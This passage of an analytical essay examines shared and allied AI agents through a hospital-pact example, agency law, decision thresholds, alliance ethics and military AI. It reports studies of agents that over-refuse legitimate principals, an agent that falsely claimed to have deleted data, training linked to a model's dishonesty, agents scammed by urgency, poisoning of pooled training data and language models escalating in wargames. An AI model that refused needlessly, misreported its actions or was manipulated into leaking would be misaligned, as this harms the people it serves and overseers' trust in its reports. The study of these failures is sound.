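| Selective models | 14% | 12% | 9% | 18% |
| Over-refusing models | 67% | 3% | 82% | 1% |

Li and Shi then wrote a prompt with seven rules, including one to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose credentials and urgency prove nothing. It cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but it did not help the over-refusing models and made some of them worse. It also caused a new mistake, in which the agent took its principal for the counterparty and refused to help. This happened in 9 of 12 trials designed to provoke it, and in 3 of 12 once each message was labeled with its sender. A shared agent would be especially prone to this confusion, because hospital A may be its principal in one message and the other side of a dispute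 in the next.

Li and Shi tried prompting, several ways of training small models to imitate a well-behaved one, reinforcement learning and more training data, but could not get both leaks and unnecessary refusals very low at the same time. They conclude that the trade-off is structural, and see a similar one in Anthropic's account of two Claude models. According to that account, training in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam.

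A later result gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. In *Loyal Agents*, published in September 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues trained small models directly for loyalty. After each reply, a second model that had not seen the principal's private information tried to infer as much of it as possible. The agent's reward was its score for task progress minus half of a score for the information the second model recovered. The researchers also trained the agents to base decisions on evidence their principals had authorised and to disregard manipulative material such as invented endorsements.

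The training reduced leakage without making the agents less useful. Llama-3.1-8B's leakage score fell from 37.0% to 5.6%, while its task progress score rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. Qwen3-4B's leakage score fell from 57.7% to 19.0%, and its task progress score rose from 52.5% to 59.5%. Decisions under manipulation also improved, with Llama's accuracy rising from 58.6% to 71.3%. Huang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned to lie instead of withholding information. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of the replies they sampled, and the rates were similar before and after training.

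Training reduced Qwen3-4B's refusals of legitimate requests on PrincipalBench from 41.7% to 11.1%, and its leaks of secrets from 12.0% to 10.2%. So training can reduce both, at least for a model that starts out refusing too much. This does not refute Li and Shi, whose claim is about the best available combinations of leak and refusal rates. One of their trained Llama models had 7 leaks and 15 refusals in 108 trials, and Huang and colleagues' percentages for Qwen3-4B correspond to about 11 leaks and 12 refusals, so neither model is better on both counts.

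Both studies bear only indirectly on coalitions, because each has one principal and an outsider whose interests the agent may set aside. In a coalition, the other party may be a principal too. Suppose A tells the shared agent in confidence that A has stopped paying the supplier. If the agent keeps the secret, it stays loyal to A but helps entrap B and C. Warning them would count as a leak under PrincipalBench. Training an agent to protect its principal's secrets cannot determine which principal it should protect here. Huang and colleagues' simulated opponent also starts with no access to the principal's private record, whereas a coalition partner may already know a great deal.

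### What the law asks of an agent with two principals

The law has rules for when a person may act for more than one client. AI agents are not legal agents in most current settings, so these rules mainly guide what a shared agent ought to do. The usual reference in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law. Under it, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and must not support an adverse party in a connected transaction. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that someone who serves several principals needs the informed consent of all of them.

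The law also allows several "coprincipals" to appoint one agent for the same matter, as Kolt explains, and the agent's relationship with each may change as the matter develops. The three hospitals could therefore hire one human security manager if each knew about and accepted the manager's duties to the other two.

That manager would still have to decide what to do with A's secret about the unpaid bill. An agent must tell a principal what the principal would want to know, but must not use one principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes. The hospitals could avoid the conflict by agreeing in advance that the manager may share anything that bears on the cause of an alarm. Kolt writes that duties of loyalty are meant to bring conflicts of interest to light before they do damage. These duties also save principals from writing instructions for every possible conflict.

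It would be much harder to rely on an AI agent to meet these duties. Consent depends on disclosure, and Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent often cannot give an accurate account of itself. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names that were still in its working context. If the shared agent told B that it had not acted on A's private information, B would have little reason to trust that statement.

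An AI agent may also mistake an outsider for a principal. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. An intruder has more people to impersonate with each additional hospital, and a successful impersonation at one hospital could affect all three.

The company that supplies the agent may also have its own interests. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. To give informed consent, the hospitals would need to know about such deals as well as their duties to one another.

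Kolt discusses a possible safeguard, a rule that presumes an agent disloyal until it shows how its actions served the user. This could work well with one principal, but an agent serving three hospitals could justify almost any decision by pointing to the one that gained from it. It would therefore need to account to each hospital separately.

### Who answers for what the agent does

Suppose the shared agent rents extra computing capacity during an attack. If a human agent did this with the hospitals' authority and told the seller who the hospitals were, the contract would be between the seller and the hospitals. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that a human agent who concealed the hospitals' identity would also become a party to the contract. This gives human agents a reason to disclose their principals and gives sellers someone else to pursue. An AI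 agent has no money to pay with, so making it a party would do neither.

The same gap appears when an agent exceeds its authority. That authority includes whatever the agent can reasonably infer from its instructions, since no principal can spell out everything. A human agent who was allowed to spend $100 on a courier but spent $150 might have to pay the extra $50. If the hospitals' software overspends, someone else must bear the loss, and the hospitals may disagree about whose instruction implied the purchase.

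Companies cannot count on avoiding liability by blaming their software. In a Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl warn against treating software as an independent legal person, because companies would use that status to limit their liability.

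The *Restatement* makes a principal liable for harm its agent does to an outsider if the principal authorised or later approved the conduct, or was negligent in selecting, training or supervising the agent. If the shared agent wrongly blocks the supplier and the supplier loses business, A might be liable for sending a careless report, and B and C for letting the agent act on one hospital's report. B and C would then have been entrapped twice, first by losing their test results and then by having to pay for a block they never asked for.

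Kolt warns that applying this law too simply could create a perverse incentive. Liability can depend on how much control a principal has over its agent, so a hospital might reduce its exposure by supervising less. He suggests asking instead which party was best able to prevent the harm and which has the resources to remedy it. Liability would then often fall on the developer or operator, though a hospital that had sent a reckless alarm would still be an obvious candidate. The principle that an employer is liable for acts within the scope of employment fits AI agents less well. Cheong and colleagues observe that courts apply it partly by asking whether an employee had personal motives, and an AI agent has none of the ordinary kind.

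### Ranking principals by their role

AI developers have tried to settle some conflicts in advance by ranking the parties that give a model instructions. Desai and Riedl describe the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. Its "chain of command" put the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. In one example, a developer had told a shop's assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products. When a user asked for a competitor's product, the assistant was supposed to decline and offer something similar from the shop. Desai and Riedl conclude that, in legal terms, such an agent would be working for the business that deployed it and not for the user.

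Ranking the parties by role helps when their roles differ, but it does not resolve a conflict between two users of the same rank. If all three hospitals instruct the shared agent as users, and A asks it to block the connection while B asks it to keep the connection open, the ranking gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The hospitals would have to supply their own rule, such as a vote, a set of weights or a requirement that all three agree.

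The order can also create inequality that nobody intended. If A sets up the agent on everyone's behalf and writes its standing instructions, A has the developer's rank and the other two are only users. An instruction from A to treat A's alarms as urgent would then override B's request to wait for evidence. B's directors might think they had joined a pact of equals and discover A's advantage only when the agent refused to restore their connection.

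## Deciding whether to support a partner

Suppose again that each hospital has its own agent. When A raises an alarm, B's agent must help or refuse before it knows whether the alarm is justified. It can decide by comparing the harm to B from helping when the alarm is false with the harm from refusing when it is real.

### A threshold for helping

Here, an alarm counts as warranted if someone is attacking A and A did not provoke the attack. The probability that A's alarm is warranted is *q*. The losses to B below are invented.

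| | Warranted alarm | Unwarranted alarm |
|---|---|---|
| B helps | *c* = 20 | *e* = 60 |
| B refuses | *a* = 100 | *r* = 10 |

If B helps A during a real attack, B loses some test results and spare capacity. If the alarm came from a mistake or a quarrel, helping harms B more, because the supplier may cut B off in return and sue it for lost business. Refusing to help during a real attack harms B the most, since the intruder may move on to B and A will not come to B's aid. Refusing to help when the alarm is unwarranted causes only some ill feeling.

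The expected cost of helping is *qc* + (1 − *q*)*e*, and the expected cost of refusing is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*r*. Helping is cheaper when

*q* > (*e* − *r*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*e* − *r*)).

Here *e* − *r* is B's extra loss from helping when it should have refused (50), and *a* − *c* is its extra loss from refusing when it should have helped (80). The threshold is 50/130, or about 0.38, so B should sometimes help even when it thinks the alarm is probably unwarranted. If *q* is 0.6, B's average loss is 36 if it helps and 64 if it refuses.

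Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews its use for tuberculosis. In one study, doctors made decisions about hypothetical patients who had HIV and might also have tuberculosis. Their choices implied a threshold of 79.6% for stable inpatients and 3.4% for unstable ones, because a very sick patient has more to lose from going untreated. The hospitals' threshold would also fall in an emergency. If A's intensive care depended on the systems under attack, the loss from refusing a warranted alarm would be 400, and B should help whenever *q* exceeded 0.12.

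People often set their thresholds higher than the formula does. For one form of tuberculosis, the calculated threshold is about 2% to 3%, yet most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues give is that doctors mind the harm they cause more than the harm they allow. B's directors may feel the same about cutting off their own laboratory. If so, they will abandon A more often than the formula justifies.

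### When support makes a partner careless

A may raise more false alarms because B is willing to help, whereas a doctor's willingness to treat tuberculosis does not make a patient more likely to have it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the medical model already assumes that the value of each outcome does not depend on the probability of disease. The hospitals' rule also assumes that *q* does not depend on B's policy, and a pact can easily violate that assumption.

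Suppose *q* is 0.6 while A is unsure of B's support, but falls to 0.3 once B guarantees it. B's loss is then 48 if it helps and 37 if it refuses, so it should refuse. But if B keeps refusing, A will become careful again, *q* will return to 0.6, and B should help, so neither policy remains best after A adjusts to it.

This moral hazard is the core of the alliance dilemma. If B guarantees support, A raises more false alarms, but if B refuses, A becomes so careful that most of the alarms B ignores are real.

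The loss per alarm understates the problem, because a careless partner also raises more alarms. Suppose A suffers six attacks a year that warrant an alarm, whatever B does, and raises an alarm for each. Including false alarms, A raises ten alarms a year when *q* is 0.6 and twenty when *q* is 0.3.

| B's policy | A's conduct | Alarms a year | Cost per alarm | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | Careful | 10 | 36 | 360 |
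| Always helps | Careless | 20 | 48 | 960 |
| Always refuses | Careful | 10 | 64 | 640 |

With these figures, B loses more by giving a guarantee that makes A careless than by never helping. B would do best if it always helped while A believed that it might not, but after a few alarms A would learn that B always helps.

It is less certain that real allies behave like this. In *Ally provocateur*, Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) looked at which states started military disputes between 1816 and 2000. They distinguished pacts that promise help only if an outsider attacks from unconditional pacts, which also cover an ally that strikes first to head off a threat. They expected unconditional pacts to embolden "revisionist" states, those that had publicly said they wanted to change the status quo.

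Each observation covered one state's conduct towards one other state in one year. Revisionist states with an unconditional pact started a dispute in 109 of 159 observations (69%), compared with 1,505 of 3,067 (49%) for revisionist states without one. Non-revisionist states hardly ever started a dispute, even with such a pact (21 of 10,294).

Benson, Bentley and Ray call the effect of unconditional alliances on revisionist states dramatic. But once they controlled for factors such as shared borders and relative power, the predicted chance that a revisionist state would start a dispute was 32.1% with no alliance and 32.5% with an unconditional one. The large gap in the raw figures may arise partly because states offer unconditional alliances to allies that already face serious threats. The study is better evidence that an alliance is dangerous when a state already wants to fight than that an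 alliance makes a state want to fight.

Other work also casts doubt on whether defence pacts generally make states more aggressive. Good Authority, a website where political scientists discuss current affairs, calls the evidence for this "at best mixed", partly because allies can refuse to help. *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* (2025) finds that alliances restrain their members most when the partner is a major power. By analogy, C would be less likely than A to raise a careless alarm, because C depends on A and has more to lose by annoying it.

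Boldness can even help deter threats. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay model a challenger that may threaten a state, which then fights or gives in. Suppose the stakes are worth 0.5 and the challenger would win a war with probability 0.3. Without help, the state will fight only if the damage it suffers from war would be less than 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A promise of aid worth 0.4 raises that limit to 0.6, so the state will fight some wars it would otherwise have avoided.

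The result depends on the challenger's own cost of war. If that cost is 0.4, the challenger expects to lose 0.1 by fighting (0.3 − 0.4). Once it is sure that the state will resist, it makes no threat, and the ally never has to act on its promise. If the cost is 0.2, the challenger expects to gain 0.1 by fighting and will make the threat anyway. The promise then only leads to more wars, and the two allies would do better without a pact.

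In the hospital pact, an intruder looking for an easy target might leave A alone if it knew that B and C would help. The supplier might also concede the fee dispute if it expected to face all three hospitals. But if A's agent is careless about checking its alarms and asks for help with one set off by a software update, B takes on the burden of helping and deters no one.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game with a similar incentive. An agent pays for information that mainly helps the next member of its team, and its teammates can barely see how much effort it made. A's agent is in this position when it decides how thoroughly to check an alarm. The paper also describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025) in which language models offered contracts to other models, which chose how hard to work. The models preferred enforceable incentives over trust,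 and they behaved more as game theory predicts when they deliberated more. If that holds for alarms, an agent that reasons for longer may become more careless at B's expense, since game theory predicts carelessness under a guarantee.

### What a check is worth

B has a third option, which is to find out whether the alarm is warranted before it acts. Suppose a check costs *d* and is always right. B then helps only when the alarm is warranted, at a total expected cost of

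*d* + *qc* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

At *q* = 0.6, this total is *d* + 16, compared with 36 for helping without a check, so checking is worthwhile if *d* is below 20. At *q* = 0.3, the total is *d* + 13, compared with 37 for refusing, the best alternative, so checking is worthwhile if *d* is below 24. The check is most valuable, worth about 31 before subtracting *d*, when *q* is at the threshold of 0.38 and B would otherwise be undecided between helping and refusing.

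A good check also reduces the moral hazard. If B's agent rejects every unwarranted alarm, A gains nothing by raising one but can still count on help in a real attack. B gets the benefit of refusing without abandoning A. B's ability to escape the dilemma therefore depends largely on how accurate its checks are and how few resources they take.

In a fast conflict, B can lose a lot by checking an alarm because the attack continues while it investigates. Suppose B loses 2 for each minute of delay if the attack is real, and loses nothing else by checking. At *q* = 0.6, the expected loss is 1.2 a minute, so a check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 17 minutes. At *q* = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.6 a minute and the limit is 40 minutes. If B's directors need half an hour to convene, they have time to judge an alarm from a partner they distrust but not one from a partner they mostly trust.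 If the damage builds up ten times as fast, B's agent has about 100 seconds at *q* = 0.6 and four minutes at *q* = 0.3, too little time for a committee to meet.

Real checks make mistakes. Let *s* be the share of warranted alarms that the check confirms, and *t* the share of unwarranted ones that it rejects. The formulas in de Rooij and colleagues give two limits on when B should use it:

- Lower limit: (1 − *t*)(*e* − *r*) / ((1 − *t*)(*e* − *r*) + *s*(*a* − *c*))
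- Upper limit: *t*(*e* − *r*) / (*t*(*e* − *r*) + (1 − *s*)(*a* − *c*))

B should refuse below the lower limit even if the check confirms the alarm, and help above the upper limit even if the check rejects the alarm. The check has no value in either case because it cannot change the decision. With *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, the limits are 0.12 and 0.83. Between them the check is useful, but less so than a perfect one. It is worth 11.2 instead of 20 at *q* = 0.6, and 14.6 instead of 24 at *q* = 0.3.

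A check is much less valuable if B's agent shares the mistakes of A's agent and so rejects only 20% of unwarranted alarms. At *q* = 0.6, following the check leads to a loss of 36.8 even if the check itself adds no loss, while helping without a check leads to a loss of 36.

### Rubin's test for breaking a promise

So far, B's promise has mattered only because it changes what B stands to lose. Rubin asks when it is morally acceptable for a state to break its formal duty to defend an ally.

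Rubin rejects two extreme answers. The first is the Idealist View, on which breaking the duty is never justified. As a counterexample, Rubin imagines a war between the United States and China in which China credibly threatens a massive nuclear strike on South Korea if South Korea joins. South Korea could add almost nothing to American strength, and most of its 52 million people might die. It would seem irresponsible for its government to keep the promise.

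On the Hobbesian View, a state may break the duty whenever it likes, because states owe each other nothing beyond what serves their own power and survival. Rubin replies that even a selfish state may do best by keeping its promises. The Hobbesian premise is also probably false. Most philosophers who write about war believe that states have duties to one another even while fighting, and surveys suggest that most citizens of allied states feel obliged to defend their allies.

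Rubin's own Moderate View allows a state to break its duty if two conditions both hold:

1. The state reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon.
2. The state cannot reduce that likelihood by clearly signalling its concerns to the ally.

A state's belief that its ally is planning to entrap it is reasonable if any state in the same position would reach roughly the same conclusion in good faith from objective evidence, even if the ally has no such plan. The danger must also be close and concrete, and the state must have done its best to raise its concerns candidly, through the proper channels and at the right level, early enough for the ally to answer. A state that suspected its ally but said nothing still has to help. A threat to a state's survival, like the one to South Korea, is a separate justification for refusing.

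The signalling condition is stricter than some definitions in research on AI agents. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), on negotiation between agents, counts a broken commitment as abandonment only if the agent gave no public warning and did not retract or renegotiate. Under that definition, B's withdrawal would not count as abandonment if B publicly announced it beforehand. Rubin would also ask whether B had good grounds and had first tried to change A's mind.

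Rubin's first argument for the Moderate View is that entrapment itself breaches the alliance. An ally that exploits a promise of defence to pursue an aggressive policy uses its partner as a mere means, which Kant held to be wrong, and forfeits its claim to help until it stops. Rubin imagines a Greek government that plans to provoke Turkey into attacking a Greek drillship, so that France will have to join a war over Cyprus. Greece carries on after France protests, first through diplomats and then in a call between leaders, so on Rubin's view France is allowed to stay out of the war.

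South Dakota Humanities Council's *Does a President's War of Choice Obligate Treaty Partners* describes Alexander Hamilton's 1793 argument that the United States did not have to join France's war with England, because its alliance with France was defensive and France had started the war. This older rule would not clearly excuse France in Rubin's example. Turkey fires first, so a test of who began the fighting might favour Greece. The hospitals have the same difficulty if A withholds payment until the supplier retaliates.

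The second argument is about consequences. An ally that expects its partner to refuse has less reason to try entrapment, which helps both of them and keeps the alliance intact. In Rubin's example, North Korea plans to provoke a war with South Korea, but would probably hold back if China had already made the Moderate View its official doctrine and explained it. As in the moral hazard calculation, B's policy changes A's conduct. This works only if A knows the policy and believes it, so B gains little by adopting it in secret.

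Rubin considers three objections:

- *All alliances entrap, since a state joins one in order to fight for others.* Rubin replies that this confuses entrapment with entanglement. Every alliance carries some risk of entanglement, but a state can have the benefits of an alliance without accepting reckless conduct by its ally.
- *Nobody can be certain that entrapment is coming.* Rubin compares pre-emptive war, against a near-certain and imminent attack, with preventive war, against a more distant and doubtful one. Most just war theorists permit the former and condemn the latter, although both rest on beliefs that could be wrong.
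- *Entrapment does too little harm to justify deserting an ally under attack.* Rubin answers that a war with Turkey or the United States would be extremely harmful, that the ally is to blame for it, and that a state can resume its support later but cannot undo entrapment.

The reply about entanglement is convincing. The comparison with pre-emptive war shows that an uncertain belief can sometimes justify action, but it doesn't show how probable entrapment must be to justify it. The last reply is the weakest, because abandonment can be as irreversible as entrapment. Even if B resumes its support next week, A cannot recover the patients it lost while its systems were down.

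### Where the two tests disagree

The cost rule and the Moderate View give different answers in several hospital cases. The table uses the original costs except in the last row, and assumes B has no time for a check.

| Case | Cost rule | Moderate View |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong evidence of an unprovoked attack | Help | Help |
| A checked carefully, but B puts *q* at 0.3 | Refuse | Help |
| A is provoking the supplier and has ignored B's protests, and *q* is 0.3 | Refuse | B may refuse |
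| A is provoking the supplier but B never protested, and *q* is 0.3 | Refuse | Help |
| A has ignored B's protests, but B's patient records are on A's servers, so *r* is 70 | Help | B may refuse |

In the last case, refusing leaves B worse off than helping whether or not the alarm is warranted, so the cost rule favours helping at any value of *q*. The Moderate View would excuse B for refusing, but that would not stop a hospital from losing its own records.

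Careless alarms are harder to classify. Rubin has in mind an ally that wants the war and knowingly exploits its partner, which doesn't describe an agent that merely failed to read an update notice. But if B has complained about the false alarms and A's directors have decided that better checks aren't worth the money, A is knowingly passing the risk to B. The Moderate View would then plausibly apply.

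Speed causes a further problem, because B has no time to protest if it first suspects A a few seconds after an alarm. At one point Rubin writes of signalling being unavailable or having failed, but the formal condition requires a real attempt to signal. If an attempt is required, B must help with any alarm that takes it by surprise. That seems hard to accept unless B's losses are small.

We can combine the two tests by counting a broken promise as a loss. Suppose the pact covers every alarm, and B counts any breach as a loss of 20. Then *a* rises to 120 and *r* to 30, and the threshold falls from 0.38 to 30/130, or 0.23. If A meets Rubin's conditions for losing its claim, B drops the extra 20 and the threshold returns to 0.38. The promise therefore makes B help in some doubtful cases, but not all.

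Some philosophers would object to measuring a promise, a patient's health and a supplier's goodwill in the same units. *Proportionality, Defensive Alliance Formation, and Mearsheimer on Ukraine* argues that even forming a defensive alliance is permissible only if the expected good counterbalances the expected harm, but that the values involved are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. An agent still has to act on some ranking of them, so B's directors should choose the figures and defend them. It would be dishonest to present the figures as facts that the agent discovered.

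### Whether the agent may decide

B's agent can judge whether an alarm is warranted by estimating *q* and comparing it with a threshold that the directors have set. In a fast attack, only the agent can do this in time. Deciding that A has lost its claim to help is a different judgment, because it accuses another hospital of bad faith and could end the pact or lead to a lawsuit. Rubin expects states to raise such concerns at diplomatic or ministerial level. The equivalent for the hospitals is a conversation between directors, which they should have before the next alarm, perhaps under a consultation clause in the pact.

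*Mutual Defense Treaties and Presidential War Powers* (2026) argues that a defence treaty can itself authorise an American president to use force for an ally, and that the constitutional basis for defending a country without a treaty is weaker. By the same reasoning, when the directors sign the pact, they authorise B's agent to help with a covered alarm, so it needn't ask them each time. Signing does not authorise the agent to suspend the pact.

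There are also practical reasons to keep that decision away from the agent. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about who was responsible had little connection with how they compromised. If B's agent refused to help and blamed A, that might not be the real reason. A simple change of persona also affected how much risk the agents took, so the directors could accidentally change B's effective threshold when they rewrote the agent's instructions.

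An agent may also be wrong about who can release it from a promise. A can release B from helping, because B made the promise to A. B's directors can order their agent not to help, but that breaks the promise rather than cancelling it. C cannot release B, and neither can an intruder who writes to B's agent claiming that the emergency is over.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace. Smaller models kept their promises even after the person they had promised released them, while larger models and those that reasoned at length dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models reinstated a promise when a bystander told them to. Telling the models who had the right to release a promise fixed only some of these mistakes. They also needed a record of whether each promise was still in force, which an agent can keep for itself.

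If B's agent finds strong evidence of entrapment at night, when no director has raised the matter with A, it can decide on the two kinds of help separately. Lending spare capacity does little harm if the alarm is unwarranted, so the agent needs little evidence that the alarm is warranted before lending it. It needs much stronger evidence to block the supplier, because a block does far more harm and may be impossible to reverse. The agent can lend the capacity at once, tell A why it has not yet imposed the block, and wake a director.

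## AI in military alliances and simulated crises

Armed forces already use AI to find targets and steer unmanned craft, so allied governments face a version of the hospitals' problem. Hospital B's agent can wake a director when it doubts an alarm, but an agent in a military alliance would have to wake ministers in several capitals, who would then have to agree. Most of the evidence on how allied governments might handle this problem comes from arguments about how alliances work and from simulated crises in which language models play governments.

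### Less time to consult

Allies are slow to agree on using force because each government has its own interests, voters and tolerance for risk. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI will give them less time to agree. The allies' systems will detect threats sooner and require quicker responses. The adversary's systems will let it act faster, and perhaps more often, since an unmanned attack puts none of its people at risk.

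In one American exercise, a sensor in space detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically sent a reconnaissance system to look more closely. A command system then used AI to choose the best platform for a strike, and passed the target's details to a nearby destroyer. Such speed is useful to a country that decides alone. But suppose the network reports that a rival is about to move its missile launchers out of their base, and allies disagree about whether to strike. If they are still discussing it when the launchers disperse, the effect is the same as if they had decided not to strike.

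Allies may also disagree about whether to trust an AI's conclusions. A commander can ask a human analyst to justify a conclusion, but even researchers often cannot explain how a neural network reached one. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 43% of respondents in Turkey trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 13% in Japan. Public opinion only roughly predicts what a defence ministry would do, but it can limit a government's choices. Another survey found that 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Both countries host American bases, and their governments might forbid an ally to use such weapons on their soil. An ally that had planned its operations around those weapons might feel abandoned, even though its host had broken no promise.

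A fake video of a president questioning the alliance would make allies fear abandonment, and one of the president threatening a reckless attack would make them fear entrapment. Forgers could also imitate commanders. In 2019 criminals used AI to copy the voice of a British energy executive and got an employee to send them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Troops who have seldom worked with foreign officers may be just as easy to fool as that employee.

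An adversary could also corrupt the data that allies pool to train their target-recognition systems. It would only have to break into the least protected country's files to spread the error to every ally.

NATO has had to adapt to shorter warnings before. Until 1978, analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack on Western Europe, which left NATO a week to decide on its response. As Soviet-bloc forces improved, analysts cut their estimates to 14 days for the preparation and four for the decision. NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without political approval, improved its communications and practised its alerts more often. It later considered letting lower-level commanders fire missile interceptors under agreed rules, because there would be no time for a council to meet while a missile was in flight.

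Lin-Greenberg recommends similar delegation for operations at machine speed, along with formal agreements on AI, software that detects forgeries, and wargames in which leaders practise with these systems. Delegation and formal agreements shift the balance between the risks of abandonment and entrapment. A formal agreement makes it harder for a state to back out, which reassures its allies but, as Snyder noted, can also trap it. Delegation speeds up both help and mistakes. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments did not want, and that delegation gives forgers more opportunities.

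Detecting forgeries has no such drawback, because it helps an ally refuse a false request without refusing a real one. Pooling evidence would help in the same way, but states hesitate to share raw intelligence because it can reveal how they collected it. Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, which computes a joint answer from inputs that each party keeps secret. Allies could then identify possible targets without seeing one another's files. But nobody could inspect the evidence behind the answer, so corrupted data would be harder to find.

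### Craft that allies control for one another

Lin-Greenberg wrote when most military AI analysed images or guided a single country's vehicles. Oktenli describes how far allied operations have moved since. In February 2026, more than 200 personnel from Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous systems on Australia's east coast. The exercise, Maritime Big Play, is part of AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. It included a live strike by a one-way attack munition, which destroys itself when it hits. Earlier exercises in the series had shown that the three navies could control one another's autonomous craft.

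This arrangement spreads responsibility for a single machine over several states. If a British operator directs an Australian-owned craft and it fires on a Chinese vessel, the United States, which is allied to both Britain and Australia, may have to deal with China's response. The craft is more like the hospitals' shared agent than like three separate agents under a pact.

Each ally builds its own national rules into its systems, governing when a machine may attack, when it must ask a human and when it must stop. The American rules are in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which Oktenli says requires rigorous testing and senior review to prevent unintended attacks. Other allies' rules reflect their own laws and politics, so craft from two allies in the same formation might react differently to the same approaching ship.

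Alliance procedures for grave decisions assume that ministers have time to talk. In December 2024 the United States and Japan issued such guidelines for extended deterrence, the American promise to deter attacks on an ally as well as on itself. Oktenli warns of "entrapment at machine speed", in which an ally's machine attacks first and the United States could be drawn into an escalation it never chose, with no time to consult beforehand.

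The term "entrapment" is slightly too broad here. If the ally had tested its system poorly or given it reckless rules, the United States would be entrapped. If the system followed careful rules that Washington had accepted, the result would be entanglement, because nobody would have behaved recklessly. The American government could still decline to fight, as governments usually have, but events would move too fast for it to do so in time. China might retaliate against all three countries before Washington could distance itself, and might not believe Washington's explanation.

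An adversary can also probe the differences between allies' national rules by staging small provocations, noting which allies' machines respond, and inferring the rules from the pattern. China has applied pressure at sea and in the air, short of armed conflict, for more than a decade, and Russia has done the same to NATO members. Such provocations could also damage trust within an alliance. If one ally's craft opens fire and its partner's craft beside it does nothing, the first ally may mistake a difference in programming for desertion.

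Oktenli proposes three remedies:

- **Authority profiles.** Each ally publishes a standard statement of what its systems may do on their own, what triggers human review and how to recall a pending action.
- **Shared reversion standards.** Allies agree on one tested procedure that can halt any coalition system, whatever flag it flies.
- **An autonomy annex.** Agreements such as the one between the United States and Japan set out in advance how allies will report, review and, if necessary, walk back an attack by an autonomous system.

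Publication seems the most doubtful part. Oktenli warns that visibly different rules let adversaries see where the alliance hesitates, and a published profile would make this even easier. Allies could share the details with one another in confidence and publish only general limits.

A common halt procedure would protect a state from a partner's runaway machine. It could also let a nervous ally switch off another's defences during a battle, and an intruder who learned the procedure could disable the whole coalition's. The allies would have to agree on who may use it and on whose craft. The annex carries less risk, but it would mainly help after a shot had been fired, when the allies had to persuade the adversary that nobody had ordered it.

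In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking allies issued joint guidance on AI agents, urging organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. Oktenli cites this as evidence that allies can agree on such matters. But advising organisations in general is much easier than disclosing when one's own weapons will fire, and Oktenli writes that no existing effort yet provides that disclosure.

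### Language models as governments

Oktenli gives no example of an autonomous system committing an ally to a conflict, and no government would create one as an experiment. Researchers have instead asked language models to play governments in invented crises.

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Elbaum and Panter (2025) summarise and partly repeat it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played eight nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none had calmed the situation by the end. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers.

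Elbaum and Panter tested whether a user with no technical training could reduce this escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and started from a neutral situation with no invasion or cyberattack. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, and separately added a short passage to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

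| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write out a plan for avoiding escalation reduced escalation far more than telling it about escalation, which had little effect. With the de-escalation request, no nation used nuclear weapons in any run. Tension still rose over the fortnight, but the average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

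Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten runs of one small model are weak evidence for that. A low temperature makes a model pick its most likely action more consistently, which helps only if that action is mild. They also cite Jensen and colleagues, who found that models differed widely in how much they escalated, even at a temperature of zero.

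The study also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a government that settles a crisis and one that deserts its ally can get the same low score. If hospital B's directors told their agent to look for ways to de-escalate, it would probably block the supplier less often, both on a false alarm and when A was under a real attack.

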